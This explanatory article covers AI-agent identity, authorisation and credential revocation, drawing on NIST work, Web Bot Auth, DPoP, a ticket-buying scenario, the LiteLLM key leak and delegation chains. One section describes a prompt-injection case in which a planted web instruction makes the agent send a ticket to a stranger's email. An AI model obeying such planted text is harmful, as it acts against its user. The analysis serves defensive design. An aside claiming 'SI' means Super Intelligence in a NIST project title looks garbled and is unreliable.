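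| Delegated access token | The app or agent the service registered | No | No | Yes, within stated limits | Shows what the user approved |

### NIST's project

NIST is encouraging organisations to build on existing standards rather than invent new ones for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on this in February. NIST asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on how to stop malicious text from taking control of them. It got more than 600 responses and plans to build a demonstration, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

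There is no finished agent standard yet. In September 2026 NIST completed its general guidelines on protecting access tokens, and in October it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the responses and is still accepting comments (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the centre now uses in place of "AI".) PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said US government agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

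### Buying a ticket

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy her one concert ticket for at most $80. A careful operator and a careful shop could combine these schemes as follows.

1. Ana logs in to the shop and approves the agent. The shop issues an access token that allows one ticket to that concert, for up to $80, within the next ten minutes.
2. The agent runs on its operator's servers, where a workload certificate gives it access to the service that signs web requests.
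3. The agent finds a ticket for $70 and prepares the order. The signing service signs the shop's name, the instruction to buy and a hash of the order.
4. The shop fetches the operator's public keys, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature and its expiry time.
5. The shop checks that the token is valid and that the order is within its limits, then charges Ana and keeps the signed request.

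| Question | What the shop can check | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Someone with a key published at this address signed the order | Which company controls the address, unless the shop already knows |
| Software | Nothing | Which program prepared the order |
| Model | Nothing | Which model chose the ticket |
| Authority | Someone logged in as Ana approved a purchase within these limits | Whether Ana wanted this ticket |
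| Record | The order arrived with a valid signature | What the agent read and did beforehand |

The shop never receives the workload certificate. It may have enough information for an ordinary sale without it, since shops don't normally ask which browser a customer used to choose a ticket, but the gaps in what it knows matter when something goes wrong.

### If someone copies the key

This purchase involves two secrets, the operator's signing key and Ana's access token. Many access tokens, like API keys, are bearer credentials, which means they work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copied Ana's token from a log file could use it until it expired or the ticket was bought.

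The alternative is to make the agent prove each time that it holds a particular key. One standard way of doing this with OAuth, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), works as follows:

1. The agent creates a key pair and sends the public key when it asks for a token.
2. The service puts a hash of that public key in the token.
3. With each request, the agent signs a short statement that includes the time, the address and a number it has not used before.
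4. The service checks the statement and confirms that the key that signed it matches the hash in the token.

Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without the private key, so it is a strong defence against leaked files and logs. Like an HSM, it offers only weak protection against an intruder on the machine who can request signatures.

If the thief copies only the operator's signing key, they can send requests that appear to come from the operator, but they can't charge Ana's account without her token. To stop the thief, the operator has to remove the public key from its website. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key, so a shop may keep accepting the old one until its saved copy expires. The sample file in the draft lets websites save the keys for 24 hours. If the operator removed the key at noon on Wednesday, a shop that had refreshed its copy a minute earlier could accept the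 thief's requests until 11:59 on Thursday.

Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster. A short lifetime limits how long a copied signature can be used, but anyone who has copied the key can keep making new signatures.

### If a web page misleads the agent

Agents read web pages, and a page can contain text written to look like instructions. Planting such text is called prompt injection. Suppose Ana's agent is comparing tickets and reads a page with a planted instruction to enter a stranger's email address for delivery. The agent mistakes the instruction for part of its task and puts the address in the order.

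The request would pass every check at the shop, because the operator's real key signed it, Ana approved a purchase, and the price is under $80. But the action is not what Ana wanted. As in the TanStack attack, the credentials correctly show where the request came from but not that someone else influenced it. Better key protection would not help, because nobody stole a key.

Narrower permission would help. If the token allowed delivery only to the email address in Ana's account, the shop would reject the order. Ana's $80 limit already prevents the page from making the agent buy ten front-row seats. But the agent could still choose a bad seat at the right concert, and Ana can't anticipate every detail when she approves the token.

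The shop could ask Ana to confirm the final order, which would work if she read it. NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them without looking. Criminals already exploit this by sending login prompts until a tired victim accepts one. As an alternative, NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. It seems sensible to save confirmations for steps that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payment.

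If Ana disputes the charge, the signed request is good evidence that the order came from her agent's operator, but it doesn't record the page that misled the agent. Only the operator is likely to have a log of the pages the agent read, and it may be reluctant to share that log if it makes the agent look easy to fool.

### If the operator swaps the model

Suppose the operator replaces the model with a cheaper one that is easier to mislead. The web address, signing key and workload certificate can all stay the same, so the shop would see no difference. An agent card might show a new version number, but only if the operator updated the card.

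The operator could put the model's name or the hash of its weights in a signed card. That would make a false statement easier to prove later, but it would not show which model handled Ana's order. Hardware attestation could provide better evidence, if its keys are safe. It would have to cover the computer that runs the model, but many operators rent their models from another company through an API. Such an operator can honestly report which model it requested but cannot check which one its supplier ran.

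This gap probably matters more to Ana than to the shop. The shop mainly needs to know that the order is authorised and that it will be paid. Ana is relying on the model's judgement and may have chosen the agent because of it.

### The LiteLLM master key

LiteLLM makes free software that developers use to connect their programs to many AI models. On 27 May 2026, somebody at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to a system that runs its AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

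The agent system held a GitHub token so its agents could propose code changes. The token should have allowed little more than that, but it had the full permissions of the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation. The attacker used it to get more credentials, including those of two engineers. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. An outside researcher reported it within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it about an hour and a quarter later.

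LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule that week, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The attacker could not have copied the device in the office, but a two-person rule gives little protection if the system accepts two bearer tokens as proof of two people.

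LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in its incident reports that its own release system built and signed the malicious version. It has since switched from signing its container images with a stored key to Sigstore-style keyless signing. This change would not have stopped the attack, because the genuine release system did the signing.

An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, had a similar origin. The security company SOCRadar traced it through three software tools to a credential that someone had replaced but not fully revoked. Creating a new credential doesn't disable the old one, and in both cases nobody finished revoking the old one.

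### Working keys in public code

Such leaks are common. Ben Zimmermann, an independent researcher, scanned 7.25 million public repositories on Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, and found 26,400 credentials that still worked, or roughly one for every 275 repositories. About 6,000 were for the AI services of DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenAI, according to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026). One gave administrator access to an organisation's account on a major AI platform for businesses.

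Some of the credentials dated from the late 2000s. Others had been removed from the current code but remained in its history, and deleting a key from a file does not revoke it. Zimmermann sent lists to the companies with the most exposed keys, but had not confirmed by publication that they had revoked any. He also did not report whether anyone else had used the keys. The scan is good evidence that leaked keys can stay valid for years, but it doesn't show how many belonged to agents or how often thieves find them.

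Web Bot Auth signing keys could leak in the same way if operators stored them in files. Proof of possession protects against a leaked token only if the private key is kept somewhere safer than the token.

### Short-lived credentials

As with code-signing certificates, short lifetimes help when nobody responds to a leak. If LiteLLM's master key had been valid for only a day, it would have expired 135 days before the attacker tried it.

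Short-lived credentials do less against someone who can keep getting new ones, as Fox Tempest did, or against a web page that has already misled the agent. Ten minutes is enough time for an agent to place a bad order. Short lifetimes also make the agent depend on the service that issues its credentials. An agent that runs for 24 hours on ten-minute tokens needs 144 of them, and it has to stop if the issuer is down for more than ten minutes.

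### Revocation when agents delegate

Revocation gets harder when an agent passes work to other agents. Suppose Ana's agent asks a second agent to find a hotel, which asks a third to check prices. Each has a token that lasts ten minutes. Services check these tokens without contacting the issuer, to save time. Each agent can get a token for the next one by presenting its own.

Ana cancels her permission just after the first agent gets its token, which still works for ten minutes. Just before it expires, the first agent could get a new ten-minute token for the second, which could do the same for the third. Ana's cancelled permission could therefore last almost 30 minutes, or almost k × 10 minutes for a chain of k agents. If no token could outlast the one it came from, the limit would be ten minutes for a chain of any length.

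Permissions should also narrow at each step, since an agent that checks hotel prices doesn't need to buy anything. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for carrying the limits of the original permission along the chain. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. A request can carry signatures from both an agent and a remote browser that forwarded it, but Meunier and Major note that the signatures don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

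A website or other service may also check a signature once and then issue a session credential so that it doesn't have to check again. If the credential is still valid after the signature expires, whoever holds the credential keeps their access.

Revoking a credential also does not revoke others that a thief obtained with it. Revoking LiteLLM's master key on 11 October would not have been enough, because the attacker already had the GitHub tokens. Ana's agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. To shut them out fully, somebody has to know every token that came from her original approval, and different companies may have issued those tokens. Revocation cannot undo a purchase or recover data that an agent has already sent.

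### Privacy objections

An identifier that helps a shop hold an agent responsible can also help shops track the agent's user. If every customer's agent has its own permanent key, two shops can compare their records and see that the same agent bought a concert ticket from one and medicine from the other. The shops may not know the user's name at first, but either purchase could reveal it.

Meunier and Major therefore advise that a key should represent a company or a type of bot rather than a person, and that operators should avoid permanent unique identifiers where they can. If a million customers share their operator's key, the signature alone doesn't distinguish Ana from the rest. But a shop can't use the signature to pick out a misbehaving agent either, so it may block all of that operator's agents. Ana's access token identifies her to the shop where she has an account, but it needn't identify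 her anywhere else. This suggests keeping evidence about the operator separate from evidence about the user, and asking for evidence about the user only when the agent acts on someone's account.

Another approach, called selective disclosure, is to reveal only part of a signed card. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an early draft, applies this method to agent cards. The issuer signs a hash of each field, and the agent reveals only the fields a shop needs. The shop can check these against the signed hashes without seeing the rest. But if the agent shows the same signed card everywhere, the signature can serve as a tracking number. To prevent this, the issuer would have to supply many versions of the card. A shop with enough bargaining power could also demand every field.

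Another worry is that identification will become compulsory in practice, even though Web Bot Auth is voluntary. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot or is hiding something, but they leave websites free to treat unsigned requests however they like. A few large companies filter traffic for many sites, so their default settings could matter more than the standard in determining whether people and small operators can still use the web without identifying themselves.
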